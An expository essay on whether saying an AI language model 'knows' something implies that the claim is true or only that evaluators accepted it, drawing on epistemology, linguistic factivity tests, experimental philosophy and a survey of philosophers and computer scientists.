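# When an AI system is said to know something: does the claim imply truth, or acceptance by evaluators?

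## What is claimed when a model is said to know something

A knowledge ascription is a statement that someone or something knows that something is so. "Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician" is a knowledge ascription, and so is "the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia". The model here is a language model, a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to hold a conversation and answer questions. Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, counts "know" among the ten most common verbs in English, and adds that speakers talk of knowing far more often than of justification, reliability or understanding.

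Researchers who study language models use the word "know" just as freely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found knowledge claims throughout the technical literature, and their paper, *Defining Knowledge*, begins by asking whether OpenAI's GPT-4 truly "knows" that the Earth is round. Most readers will take this as a question about whether the model has the right sort of inner life, or the right sort of contact with the world, to know anything. But saying that GPT-4 knows the Earth is round also seems to imply that the Earth is round. Does it, or has the speaker only reported that the people who checked the answer accepted it?

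Whether "know" implies truth or only acceptance by evaluators matters little when everybody agrees on the answer, as they do about the Earth. It matters a good deal for a diagnosis or a new proof, and people may not notice that they are using the word differently. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that authors in different disciplines use psychological terms such as "reasoning" and "understanding" in different senses, often without stating their assumptions, and so risk talking past one another; the same risk applies to "know".

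### Knowing that and knowing how

"Know" has several senses. Susan may know Alyssa, whom she has met, know that Alyssa is a musician, and know how to play the piano. Only knowing that something is the case has a proposition, which can be true or false, as its object. Knowing who, what or whether is also knowledge of this kind. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Juan knows who won the election by knowing the proposition that answers the question. Likewise, a model that knows what the capital of Australia is knows that Canberra is the capital.

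Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing that something is the case. *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson 2001) describes a view, which philosophers credit to Gilbert Ryle, that knowing how is an ability, whereas knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. A model that knows how to translate Danish has an ability, which can be greater or lesser but which nobody would call true or false.

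Philosophers still argue over whether knowing how is separate from knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a simple form of intellectualism, the view that it isn't, on which knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The objection is that a pupil can correctly believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and says "you could swim like that too", yet still not know how to swim. Intellectualists reply that the pupil lacks a specifically practical grasp of the same truth. Whichever side is right, the question of whether "know" requires truth arises directly for knowing that.

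### Truth, belief and justification

The traditional analysis gives three conditions. A person knows that p if p is true, the person believes that p, and the person has justification for believing it. The truth condition is the requirement that p be true if anyone or anything is to know that p. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that eighty-four is prime, however sure they are. The belief condition excludes someone who has never settled the matter, and the justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as the man who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails and turns out to be right. (Calling the analysis "traditional" flatters it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was mostly its twentieth-century attackers who spelled it out.)

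The best-known argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief is in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because his evidence was about Jones, who won't get the job.

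Gettier's case shows that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. It is no reason to drop the truth condition, because Smith's belief is true and the problem is how he came to hold it. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) still hold that each of the three conditions is necessary.

Some epistemologists recognise a weaker everyday sense of "know" that doesn't require justification. The philosopher John Hawthorne's example is a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The natural answer is the number who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. People often seem to use "know" in this sense when they talk about models. Other epistemologists dismiss this use as loose. Either way, the teacher doesn't count a student who writes "Salzburg", so even the weaker sense requires truth.

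Belief is harder to apply to machines. Fierro and colleagues substitute a model's high confidence in an answer, relative to its confidence in other possible answers, for belief. Someone can accept or reject that substitute without taking a position on whether knowledge requires truth.

### Two readings and a position between them

Let p be the answer that a model gives to some question.

On the truth-entailing reading, "the model knows that p" can be true only if p is true, whatever any evaluator thinks. Linguists call such ascriptions factive. This reading gives only one requirement for knowledge and leaves open what else a model must have, beyond a true answer, to count as knowing.

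On the acceptance reading, "the model knows that p" means that a given evaluator group accepts the model's answer p. It does not imply that p is true. The evaluator group is made up of the people, programs or models that decide whether to accept the answer, such as a panel of doctors, a single teacher, a program that compares answers with a stored list, or a second language model.

Acceptance here means acceptance by the evaluators, not by the knower. The older literature also uses the word, but differently. Roderick Chisholm's definition of knowledge, one of those Gettier attacks, has "S accepts P" in place of belief, but S is the person who is supposed to know, and Chisholm lists the truth of P as a separate condition. On the acceptance reading, a model still does not know everything it asserts. Fierro and colleagues mention that extreme possibility, which they call deflationary, and point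 out that it conflates assertion with knowledge. If a model repeatedly asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia but its evaluators reject the answer, the model does not know this on the acceptance reading.

An intermediate position requires what is known to be true but lets the required quality of evidence vary. The philosopher John MacFarlane, who has developed this position in most detail, illustrates it in *The Assessment Sensitivity of Knowledge Attributions* (2004) with a car in a driveway. Its owner, at work several miles away, says he knows where the car is. A colleague asks how he knows that nobody has stolen it. He admits that he doesn't, and then concedes that he doesn't know the car is in the driveway either. He has learned nothing new about the car, but he and his colleague now demand more evidence.

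In *Relativism and Knowledge Attributions*, MacFarlane (2009) proposes that the truth of a knowledge claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it, at the time they assess it. Such a claim is called assessment-sensitive. He contrasts this view with contextualism, on which the speaker's own situation fixes the standard, and with standard invariantism, which involves no such choice of standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* illustrates assessment-sensitivity with the sentence "Galileo knows the earth revolves around the sun", whose truth depends on the standards that apply where someone is judging it.

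The middle position differs from the acceptance reading because the assessor sets only the standard of evidence, while the facts come from the world in which the speaker made the claim. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" to one wording of the question and "Sydney" to another. Fierro and colleagues give a similar example with Berlin and Hamburg. A relaxed assessor may accept one correct answer, while a strict one may require the same answer under every rewording. On the middle position, they can disagree about whether the model knows that Canberra is the capital, but no standard allows it to know that Sydney is, because that is false.

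### One question, four outcomes

Suppose the evaluators are a panel of volunteers who grade, from memory and perhaps wrongly, a model's answer to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answers either "Canberra", which is true, or "Sydney", which is false. Suppose also that the model meets every condition for knowledge other than truth, including confidence, good grounds and the absence of Gettier-style luck, so that disputes about those conditions don't affect the verdicts. Each cell gives the verdict on the claim "the model knows that p", where p is the model's answer.

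| | The panel accepts the answer | The panel rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true ("Canberra")** | Truth-entailing reading: true. Acceptance reading: true. | Truth-entailing reading: true. Acceptance reading: false. |
| **The answer is false ("Sydney")** | Truth-entailing reading: false. Acceptance reading: true. | Truth-entailing reading: false. Acceptance reading: false. |

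The readings differ only in the cells for a false answer that the panel accepts and a true answer that it rejects. (Without the supposition about confidence and grounds, they would also differ over a lucky "Canberra" in the top left cell, but that disagreement would be about justification.) The middle position agrees with the truth-entailing reading throughout the bottom row. In the top row, its result depends on how demanding the assessor is. A panel that rejects "Canberra" because it thinks the capital is Sydney is mistaken about Australia, and changing the standard would not correct that mistake.

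If a panel of evaluators accepted every true answer and no false one, defining knowledge by truth or by acceptance would still mean different things, but both definitions would give the same result for every answer the panel judged. How much the choice between them matters in practice therefore depends on how often evaluators accept false answers and how often they reject true ones.

### Why the difference is easy to miss

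A panel member who has just accepted "Sydney" will say that the model knows that Sydney is the capital, whichever reading she follows. Accepting an answer means taking it to be true, so on the truth-entailing reading she will say this because she thinks Sydney is the capital and the model has said so. On the acceptance reading, she will say it because her panel has accepted the answer. She can't pick out the false answers among those she currently accepts, because she would stop accepting any answer she recognised as false, so every answer in the left-hand column seems to her to be true as well as accepted, like "Canberra".

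MacFarlane noticed a similar effect among the philosophers' theories. Contextualism and a rival theory, which says the standard for knowledge depends on the supposed knower's situation, make the same predictions about "I know that p" because the speaker and the supposed knower are the same person at the same time. He tells the theories apart by varying the speaker and the tense, and the same method works for claims about what a model knows.

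A geographer who wasn't on the panel might read its marks. On the acceptance reading, she can truthfully say that the model knows, for that panel, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even if she has no opinion on the matter. On the truth-entailing reading, saying this would endorse the panel's mistake, so she has to say that the panel *thinks* the model knows it.

Suppose instead that the panel itself checks an atlas two days later and learns that Sydney is not the capital of Australia. On the truth-entailing reading, the members must withdraw their claim that the model knew on Tuesday that Sydney was the capital, because the claim was false when they made it. On the acceptance reading, they have nothing to withdraw. The model knew the answer on Tuesday because they accepted it then, and it stopped knowing it on Thursday because they no longer did, although neither the model nor the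 capital had changed.

"Here" behaves in this second way. In one of MacFarlane's examples, a train passenger says "it's very urban here", sees suburbs a minute later, says that it isn't very urban here, and stands by the earlier remark. MacFarlane argues that "know" works differently, because people retract their old knowledge claims. But the retractions he describes follow a rise in standards rather than the discovery that p was false all along, so they bear on the acceptance reading only indirectly.

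The two readings also differ on whether evaluators disagree. Suppose a second panel rejects "Sydney" and says that the model does not know that Sydney is the capital. On the truth-entailing reading, the two panels contradict each other and at most one can be right. If each panel's claim is about its own acceptance, both are right and they do not disagree. In a similar example from MacFarlane, Joe says Chiara is tall, meaning for a fifth-grader, and Sarah says she is not, meaning for an American woman, so they do not disagree either. A defender of the acceptance reading could restore the dispute by taking both panels to be talking about a single group, such as all competent geographers. But the panels would then disagree about what geographers accept, not about which city is Australia's capital.

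### What makes a claim true and what entitles someone to make it

On the truth-entailing reading, a careful evaluator's acceptance can justify saying that a model knows something, but whether the model knows it also depends on whether it is true. Suppose the panel had checked "Sydney" against a reputable atlas with a misprint. Its members would have had good reason to say that the model knew the capital of Australia, but they would have been wrong. Gettier opens his paper by noting that a person can be justified in believing something false, and this applies to evaluators too. On the acceptance reading, the evaluators' acceptance both justifies the claim that the model knows something and settles whether that claim is true.

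On the truth-entailing reading, the requirement of truth is separate from acceptance, because a claim can be true even if nobody can establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at, which may have landed heads even if nobody can ever tell. An obvious objection is that people have access to the truth only through somebody's judgement, so requiring truth adds nothing to requiring acceptance. The objection does show that people who apply the truth condition must rely on fallible checks, but it doesn't follow that the condition means passing those checks.

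The gap between truth and entitlement also limits what anyone can learn from the way people talk. MacFarlane warns that usage is direct evidence only of when speakers find a sentence reasonable to assert, not of when it is true. People exaggerate, simplify and speak ironically, and they keep quiet about truths that would mislead. For example, after the home team wins with an astonishing comeback, spectators may say they "knew" it would lose. The philosopher Allan Hazlett takes such talk as evidence that "know" does not imply truth, while most epistemologists regard it as exaggeration. MacFarlane knows of no general method for choosing between these kinds of explanation, and recommends testing each explanation separately against what speakers say when challenged.

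## How speakers and experts use the word "know"

English speakers largely agree on which sentences with "know" make sense and on what follows from them. Linguists and philosophers treat that agreement as evidence of what the word means. They have mostly studied sentences about people, but their tests are easy to apply to sentences about an AI model.

### Tests for whether "know" implies truth

The simplest test of whether "know" implies truth is to say that somebody knows something and then add that it is false. In *Mythology of the Factive*, Turri (2011) imagines someone asking what Dick knows about Iran's nuclear programme. Condi replies that Dick knows Iran has built a nuclear bomb, although it hasn't built one. The reply sounds awful because, according to Turri, Condi has contradicted herself. "The model knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, although it isn't" sounds just as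 bad. The sentence is fine with "believes" or "says" in place of "knows".

This is hard to explain on the acceptance reading, under which the bad sentence would mean "The volunteers accept the model's answer that Sydney is the capital, although it isn't", a sensible thing to say about a careless panel. Listeners may find the bad sentence odd because they assume the speaker is one of the evaluators, and "We accept that Sydney is the capital, although it isn't" is odd too. But the bad sentence sounds no better coming from the geographer who wasn't on the panel, even after she has said that she disagrees with some of its marks.

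Linguists also test what a sentence implies by negating it or turning it into a question. Most implications disappear. For example, "The model wrote a French poem" implies that the model wrote a poem, but "The model didn't write a French poem" doesn't. With "know", the implication usually remains. Someone who says "The model doesn't know that Canberra is the capital" normally still conveys that Canberra is the capital, and so does someone who asks "Does the model know that Canberra is the capital?" If they used "believe" instead, neither would be committed to Canberra being the capital. Linguists say that the truth of the clause after "know" projects out of the negation or question, and that the speaker presupposes it, which means she takes it for granted instead of asserting it.

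Dudley (2017), in *The Role of Input in Discovering Presupposition Triggers*, a dissertation on how children learn these verbs, describes the contrast between "know" and "think" in similar terms. Both verbs express belief, but "think" can report a false belief and "know" can't. Speakers who say that someone knows p also typically presuppose p, while speakers who say that someone thinks p do not. (Dudley calls a verb that implies truth "veridical" and keeps "factive" for one that presupposes it.)

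A speaker can cancel the presupposition under negation. If someone says the model knows that Sydney is the capital, a natural correction is "The model doesn't know that Sydney is the capital, because Sydney isn't the capital." This correction is slight evidence against the acceptance reading, because the speaker's only reason for denying that the model knows p is that p is false. On the acceptance reading, the falsity of p would be no reason to deny it if the volunteers had accepted "Sydney".

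Projection is less regular in experiments than in textbook examples. The course notes *Experimental paradigms* describe how it is measured. The researchers first asked people how likely a statement was given some background, such as that Sophia got a tattoo given that she is a hipster. They then put the same statements under twenty expressions, including "know", "discover" and "be annoyed", and collected ratings of certainty on a slider from 0 to 1. If "know" always carried a presupposition, the ratings should be high even for unlikely statements, whereas if projection came in degrees, they should rise and fall with the statement's likelihood. Degen and Tonhauser had found that projection out of yes-or-no questions does not cleanly separate factive from non-factive expressions. *Projection variation* replicated this finding and extended it to three other constructions of the same kind.

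"She doesn't know that p" and "Does she know that p?" both suggest that p is true, but this is only weak evidence that "know" implies truth. The contradiction in "she knows that p, but p is false" is much better evidence, and anyone who thinks that people can know falsehoods has to explain that contradiction some other way.

### Knowing that stress caused ulcers

Allan Hazlett's paper *The Myth of Factive Verbs* (2010) collects natural sentences in which people "knew" something false. In the best-known one, which he adapted from a magazine article, everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, before two Australian doctors proved in the early 1980s that ulcers are actually caused by bacterial infection. In another, from the film *Titanic*, a character describes a captain who trusted that he would see any danger in time to turn, and concludes, "Everything he knows is wrong." Somebody might similarly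 say that a model trained only on medical books from the 1970s "knew" that stress caused ulcers.

People don't object to such sentences, and Hazlett argues that the best explanation is that they could be true. Turri replies that they could be true without anyone knowing a falsehood. Perhaps some people knew that stress caused some ulcers, and the doctors then proved that bacteria cause some ulcers. Perhaps what the captain knew was "wrong" only because it was no help in avoiding an iceberg. These readings are strained. The word "actually" in the ulcer sentence shows that the doctors overturned the old view rather than added to it. Turri is more convincing when he suggests that the speaker is exaggerating, as she plainly is with "everyone", and when he points out that "people in the Middle Ages knew the Earth was flat, even though it wasn't" sounds contradictory.

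Hazlett explains the contradictory sound using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Suppose one police officer asks another whether the FBI has found out how a bomb was made, and she replies, "They know the bomb was homemade." On Hazlett's account, her reply implies only that the FBI has good grounds for its belief. But if she thought the belief was false, she would have said so, since her colleague wants to find out about the bomb. He therefore concludes that the bomb was homemade, although the word "know" didn't imply it. Hazlett later explained in *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge* that his case against the truth condition seemed to need an account like this of why "S knows p" typically conveys p. In the same article, he treats the factivity of "know" as a presupposition that speakers can cancel, and argues that it therefore doesn't support the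 truth condition.

Turri objects that speakers can't cancel the implication that what is known is true, at least in the cases that matter. People can normally take back something they merely suggest. A driver who says "I drove home in rush hour traffic" suggests that traffic was heavy, but can add that it was happily very light. Someone who says "I played the lottery" suggests that she lost, but can add that she won. By contrast, "They know the bomb was homemade, although it wasn't" still sounds wrong.

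Turri also changes the story so that the rules of conversation no longer apply. The two officers are now terrorists who built the bomb in a sophisticated facility and arranged for the FBI to have excellent but misleading evidence that it was homemade. Each knows that the other knows this. If one of them says of the FBI, "They know the bomb was homemade", she can't mislead her colleague about the bomb, yet what she says still seems false. Suppose, similarly, that two engineers have secretly altered the atlas that both the model and the panel rely on, so that it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. One asks what the model has picked up about Australia, and the other replies, "It knows that Sydney is the capital." The reply sounds like a joke, but on the acceptance reading it is true, because the panel has accepted the model's answer.

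Readers may disagree with these judgements, which philosophers made about invented conversations. But even if Hazlett were right, it would not follow that "know" implies acceptance by evaluators. He holds that knowing something requires warrant for believing it, and that warranted beliefs come from reliable processes. A panel's approval gives a model no warrant, so on his view a model that had guessed "Sydney" would not know it even if every evaluator approved. If the model had instead learned the answer from a normally excellent atlas, it might know it despite every evaluator's rejection.

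### Speaking from someone else's point of view

Richard Holton's explanation of the ulcer sentence is more natural than Turri's. Gonnerman, Poag and colleagues, in *In Our Shoes or the Protagonist's?*, illustrate it with one of his examples, in which a narrator says that a woman sold a man a pig in a bag, but that he discovered at home that it was really a cat. She never sold him a pig, but readers easily understand that the narrator is describing the sale in the words the buyer would have used at the time. Holton calls this protagonist projection. He thinks it also happens with "know", as when a narrator says that a woman knew a man would never let her down, but that he did. The first example doesn't lead anyone to conclude that "pig" sometimes means an animal that somebody takes to be a pig. If Holton is right, the ulcer sentence is no reason to conclude that "know" sometimes applies to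 falsehoods.

Buckwalter (2014), in *Factive Verbs and Protagonist Projection*, tested this idea in five experiments that asked participants to choose between paraphrases. The supplementary materials contain Hazlett's ulcer sentence and a reworked version of the *Titanic* one. For the ulcer sentence, participants chose whether "everyone knew" meant that everyone thought they knew or that everyone really did know. Gonnerman and colleagues report that 91% chose "thought they knew".

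In the second experiment, a biologist, Dr Scully, looks at her notes and tells a colleague, "I know that this is a specimen of *Calcinus hazletti*". The narrator adds that it was actually a different crab, and participants chose between "thought she knew" and "really did know". In another version Dr Scully says "I believe", and participants chose between "thought she believed" and "really did believe". This version tests whether participants simply liked options containing "thought", since they would then pick one here too. Buckwalter concluded from the five experiments that people do not mean "know" literally when they apply it to falsehoods, and that knowing something still requires it to be true.

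The results were less clear for other verbs that supposedly imply truth. Ziółkowski, in *Folk Knowledge Attributions and the Protagonist Projection Hypothesis*, reports that about half of Buckwalter's participants took "learned" and "realized" literally. The test sentences may explain some of this. In one, pupils learn in school that the First World War was fought to make the world safe for democracy, and "learn" can easily mean "be taught". In the other, a badly injured traveller realises that she is going to die, but survives. Turri had already warned against examples with "going to", because somebody can truly be about to die and then not die. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that every verb on the linguists' list works like "know". Engineers say that a model "learned" a false pattern in its data, which sounds much better than saying that it knew the pattern was real.

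Participants could also choose only between "everyone really did know" and "everyone thought they knew". The first is a strong statement, so somebody who meant that doctors at the time accepted the stress theory would probably have chosen the second as the closer one. The 91% therefore counts against the view that people literally know falsehoods, but it doesn't show whether people who say "everyone knew" are adopting the point of view of those who believed the theory or reporting that experts accepted it. A third option, such as "the experts of the time accepted it", would have helped to separate these two readings.

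### How far to trust the paraphrases

Gonnerman and colleagues tested whether projection also explains why people ascribe knowledge to characters whose beliefs are true but badly founded. In one of their stories, a ten-year-old named Brian dreams that the Pythagorean theorem is true and therefore believes it. When his teacher introduces it a few days later, Brian thinks that he already knew it. Of the 186 participants whose answers the researchers kept, some agreed or disagreed that Brian already knew, while the others chose between "thought he already knew" and "really did already know". Of those given the simple question, 74.7% ascribed knowledge to Brian, compared with 40.4% of those given the paraphrases.

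Brian's belief is true, so these results don't bear directly on whether people can know falsehoods, but they do show how much the answer options matter. Gonnerman and colleagues point out that people bring conversational habits to surveys. If the answer to a question seems too obvious, a participant may look for a more interesting question behind it and answer that instead. Projection also can't be the whole explanation in Brian's case, because the 40.4% were offered the projective paraphrase and rejected it.

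Ziółkowski found that some people who say a character has ordinary knowledge take it back when they see the paraphrases used to measure projection. He gave each of 805 participants one of five stories in which somebody has a true belief. Participants first rated whether the character knew, and then chose between "thinks he knows, but he doesn't" and "really knows". Some questions were about lucky beliefs of the kind that philosophers argue over, and others were about ordinary knowledge, for comparison. In one story Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, and the comparison question is whether Bob knows that. Of the participants who had said he did, 28% took it back when they saw the paraphrases. In the comparison question for a story about a man who sees a cow from his car, 27% did. Hardly anyone did so in the other three stories. Ziółkowski suspects that the paraphrase is not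 a fully accurate measure of projection, and notes that nobody has validated it.

Most of Buckwalter's participants probably did reject the idea that everyone really knew that stress caused ulcers. Even if the paraphrases lead as many as 28% of people to withdraw good claims, that effect alone falls far short of explaining Buckwalter's 91%. The procedures differ, though, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

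Other findings point the opposite way. Bricker, in *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, writes that both laypeople and academics outside philosophy are substantially willing to ascribe knowledge of falsehoods, even when experimenters control for non-literal uses. Bricker's two sources are a published paper by Starmans and Friedman (2020), according to whose title philosophers ascribe knowledge differently from all other academics, and unpublished data that Bricker collected with a colleague. If this is right, philosophers' confidence that everybody hears a contradiction in "he knows it, but it's false" may owe something to their training. Buckwalter and Turri have themselves become less orthodox. Bricker lists two of their joint 2020 papers, one of them about approximate truth, among recent defences of non-factive knowledge. Approximate truth would not cover the answer "Sydney", however,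 because it isn't even approximately true that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Ordinary usage therefore favours the truth condition, though not unanimously. The disagreement supports the acceptance reading less than it might suggest, because someone who calls a false belief knowledge may be impressed by the evidence, speaking loosely, or treating the belief as close enough to the truth. To support the acceptance reading, an experiment would have to show that people's judgements about knowledge change with whether evaluators accept the claim, while the evidence and the facts stay the same.

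### What philosophers and computer scientists answered

Specialists openly disagree about what models know. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, recruited through the mailing lists of philosophy and computer science departments, research groups, and contacts at other universities. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The survey was voluntary and took about five minutes.

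| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do language models have knowledge now?** | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| **Can they have it in theory?** | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question too unclear, or gave some other answer. Among the computer scientists, the gap between yes and no on the first question is about one person. The difference between the two professions is much larger, though volunteers from mailing lists may not represent either profession. They were answering about models from 2024 or earlier, and might answer differently about today's.

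Most of the sceptics don't seem to object to non-human knowledge as such. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. (Fierro and colleagues left the question ambiguous on purpose, and many respondents may have been thinking of animals.)

These answers don't reveal a disagreement about truth either. Models say many true things, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a philosopher who says that models know nothing isn't disputing those facts. She presumably thinks that models lack belief, justification, or something else that knowledge requires. A computer scientist who says that models do know things can agree with her that nobody knows a falsehood.

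In another part of the survey, which bears more directly on truth, respondents rated five definitions of knowledge from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). Philosophers and computer scientists both broadly favoured definitions that require true belief and something more. For belief that comes from intellectual virtue, 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists answered 4 or 5, and for justified belief 47% and 57% did. The groups differed on true belief alone, which 49% of philosophers rated 1 or 2 and 52% of computer scientists rated 4 or 5. Most philosophers (60%) also gave a 1 or 2 to a definition based on useful predictions, though Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" misled some respondents.

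Both groups rejected the definition on which someone knows whatever is in their "knowledge bank", the only one of the five whose formal version contains no truth condition. Eighty-four per cent of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists answered 1 or 2. These answers don't establish that respondents think knowledge requires truth. Before rating the definitions, they read that a scientist had used forensic and DNA analysis to establish as a scientific fact that Sir Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Because the claim is true in the story, nobody had to decide whether a person can know something false. Respondents may also have disliked the rejected definition because it leaves out justification. None of the five definitions mentions acceptance by evaluators, so the survey doesn't show whether respondents think "know" implies such acceptance.

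Specialists are less careful in print than these preferences suggest. Fierro and colleagues found that one research team used "model beliefs" and "models' internal knowledge" interchangeably, even though beliefs can be false. A team led by Peter Hase was more careful and wrote about models' beliefs because, on the traditional view, it is harder to say that a language model knows something than that it believes it.

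### From people to machines

Participants in the experiments by Buckwalter, Gonnerman and Ziółkowski judged sentences about people. Fierro and colleagues surveyed mainly specialists, who answered about models in general rather than about any particular false answer. Applying these results to how ordinary people talk about AI systems assumes that "know" means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Not all specialists would accept this assumption. In the survey, 44% of the computer scientists and 33% of the philosophers thought that knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, though this view concerns how to define knowledge rather than how people use the word.

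Protagonist projection may also work differently with AI models. When people say that everyone "knew" that stress caused ulcers, they adopt the point of view of those who believed it, and "they thought they knew" is a natural paraphrase. A model trained on books from the 1970s may have no point of view to adopt, and some people would find "the model thought it knew" as doubtful as "the model knew". A speaker who says "the model knew" may instead be adopting the point of view of the doctors who wrote the books, or of the panel that marked the model's answers. If the point of view is the panel's, the sentence would mean nearly what it means on the acceptance reading, but only as a figure of speech.

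An experiment could separate these possibilities. Participants would read a model's answer and learn whether it was true and whether a panel had accepted it, and the experiment would vary these two facts independently. Participants would then say whether the model knew the answer or only gave one that the panel accepted. The most informative cases would be the two where truth and acceptance differ, which occur when the panel accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia or rejects "Canberra".

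### What researchers are free to mean

In sociology, "knowledge" already has a meaning close to the acceptance reading. The sociologist David Bloor wrote in 1976 that knowledge for the sociologist is "whatever men take to be knowledge". He reserved the word for what a group collectively endorses and used "belief" for what is individual or idiosyncratic. Bricker, who quotes Bloor, describes a later dispute about this usage. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig objected that sentences such as "it used to be known that the earth was flat" are illegitimate and have no theoretical motivation. Martin Kusch replied that social scientists do have a theoretical motivation, because they want to explain why certain communities find certain beliefs credible. He called the objection "a misplaced attempt at linguistic legislating".

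Kusch is right that ordinary usage can't forbid a technical term. Physicists say that someone who holds a heavy box still is doing no work on it, and nobody objects that people ordinarily call this work. If AI researchers state that "the model knows p" in their papers will mean that three doctors accepted p, evidence about ulcers and crabs can't prove them wrong, but it also can't show that their definition is a good one.

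Bloor's definition is probably easier to accept because it defines the noun "knowledge" rather than the verb "know". "The medical knowledge of the 1970s included the stress theory of ulcers" sounds fairly natural, even to people who would never say that doctors knew the theory was true. Researchers who write of the "knowledge contained in language models", a phrase Fierro and colleagues quote from the literature, may likewise mean stored information, right or wrong. But they might not say that a model that stores "Sydney" as the capital of Australia knows that Sydney is the capital.

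Hazlett draws a different lesson from the freedom to define terms. He thinks that epistemologists may insist that knowledge, as they understand it, requires truth, but that they should then stop citing ordinary talk in support, because the ordinary word means something else. Turri answers with a dilemma about the phrase "knows it is true". Nobody says that some cultures know it's true that the Earth is flat. If "knows" and "knows it is true" express the same concept, then "knows" requires truth as well. If they express different concepts, philosophers can study the one that requires truth and go on consulting ordinary speech about it. (The words "it is true" aren't enough to secure this by themselves, as Turri notes, since people can believe it is true that the Earth is flat.)

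Readers who haven't seen a technical definition of "know" will understand the word in the ordinary way. Suppose the researchers with the three doctors report that their model knows the right treatment for a disease, and a newspaper repeats the sentence without the definition. A patient who reads it will conclude that the model's answer is right. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the researchers can point to their definition, but the patient will have understood the sentence as English speakers ordinarily do.

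## Arguments from what knowledge claims are for

Linguistic evidence shows which sentences with "know" sound right to people, but not why they need the word. Some philosophers and sociologists start from that need and ask what people do for one another when they say that somebody knows something. Their work provides most of the support for the acceptance reading. If knowledge depends on how people treat one another's claims, it can seem to follow that a model knows whatever the relevant people accept from it.

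Suppose a language model says antibiotics cure the common cold. Most of its users accept the answer, but doctors rightly reject it, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act against bacteria. Does any account of what "know" is for allow the users to be right when they say the model knows antibiotics cure colds?

### Finding a good informant

Edward Craig gave the best-known account of this kind in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). According to *Knowledge and Explanation* (2020), he took the failure of existing definitions of knowledge as evidence that the concept is complex and diffuse, and proposed looking at its role in people's lives. McKenna's *'Knowledge' ascriptions, social roles and semantics* (2013) describes that role as, roughly, identifying good informants.

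*“Knowledge First” and Its Limits* (Lossau, 2022) describes how Craig starts from a primitive concept that covers only a particular need for information and the means at hand for meeting it. For example, a man with a cold wants to find out whether a remedy works and must decide which of his neighbours to ask. The concept then widens into a general mark of quality for information that people can rely on in many situations, even if they never meet the man or his neighbours.

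The man wants a correct answer from an informant. He can't check the answer against the truth, because if he had the truth he wouldn't need to ask. He has to go by signs, such as the informant's training, her past successes and what other people think of her. Acceptance by others is useful to him only as one of these signs, and signs can mislead. If the model's users recommend it to him because they all accepted its answer about antibiotics, they have recommended a bad informant. Craig's account therefore favours the truth-entailing reading.

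A defender of the acceptance reading may object that a word's purpose needn't be part of its meaning. People say "lovely weather" to be friendly, but the words are about the weather. McKenna agrees that many words have functions unconnected with their meaning, though he argues that the function of "knowledge" does bear on what "knows" means. He is writing about contextualism, not truth, but if he is right, the same reasoning should apply to truth, since a word for picking out good informants would serve that purpose badly if it applied equally to bad ones whom people trusted. If he is wrong, Craig's story supports neither reading.

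Lossau develops Craig's idea in a way that seems more favorable to the acceptance reading. He argues that knowledge is a social kind, like money, and that it provides a standard for exchanging information as money does for exchanging goods and services. He adds that people negotiate what counts as knowledge but not what counts as pain.

Money depends on acceptance, since a banknote would be a piece of paper if nobody took it in payment. But a forged note isn't genuine even when a shopkeeper accepts it. People agree that a genuine note must come from the central bank, but it isn't up to them whether a particular note did. If knowledge works the same way, people can negotiate how good an informant has to be, but the users who accepted the answer about antibiotics didn't make it knowledge by accepting it.

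Recognition isn't enough to make something an authority either, according to the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which Lange (2025) discusses in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. A person must correctly believe that the authority can help her reach her goals, such as forming true beliefs, and the authority must in fact be better placed than she is. Lange says users should withhold or reconsider their deference to an AI system when a comparably reliable human authority disagrees with it. The doctors' rejection therefore gives the users a reason to doubt that the model knows. If the users' own acceptance determined whether the model knows, the doctors' opinion would be irrelevant unless it changed the users' minds.

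### Whose standards count

Lossau points out that people want a mark of quality to be strict enough to rely on in almost any circumstances, yet not so strict that hardly any information earns it, and that these demands are hard to combine. MacFarlane's semantics offers one way to handle this conflict, because it lets the standard vary with whoever is assessing the claim. His semantics keeps the truth condition, although he calls knowledge ascriptions "temporary record-keeping devices" rather than straightforward statements of fact, which may suggest the acceptance reading.

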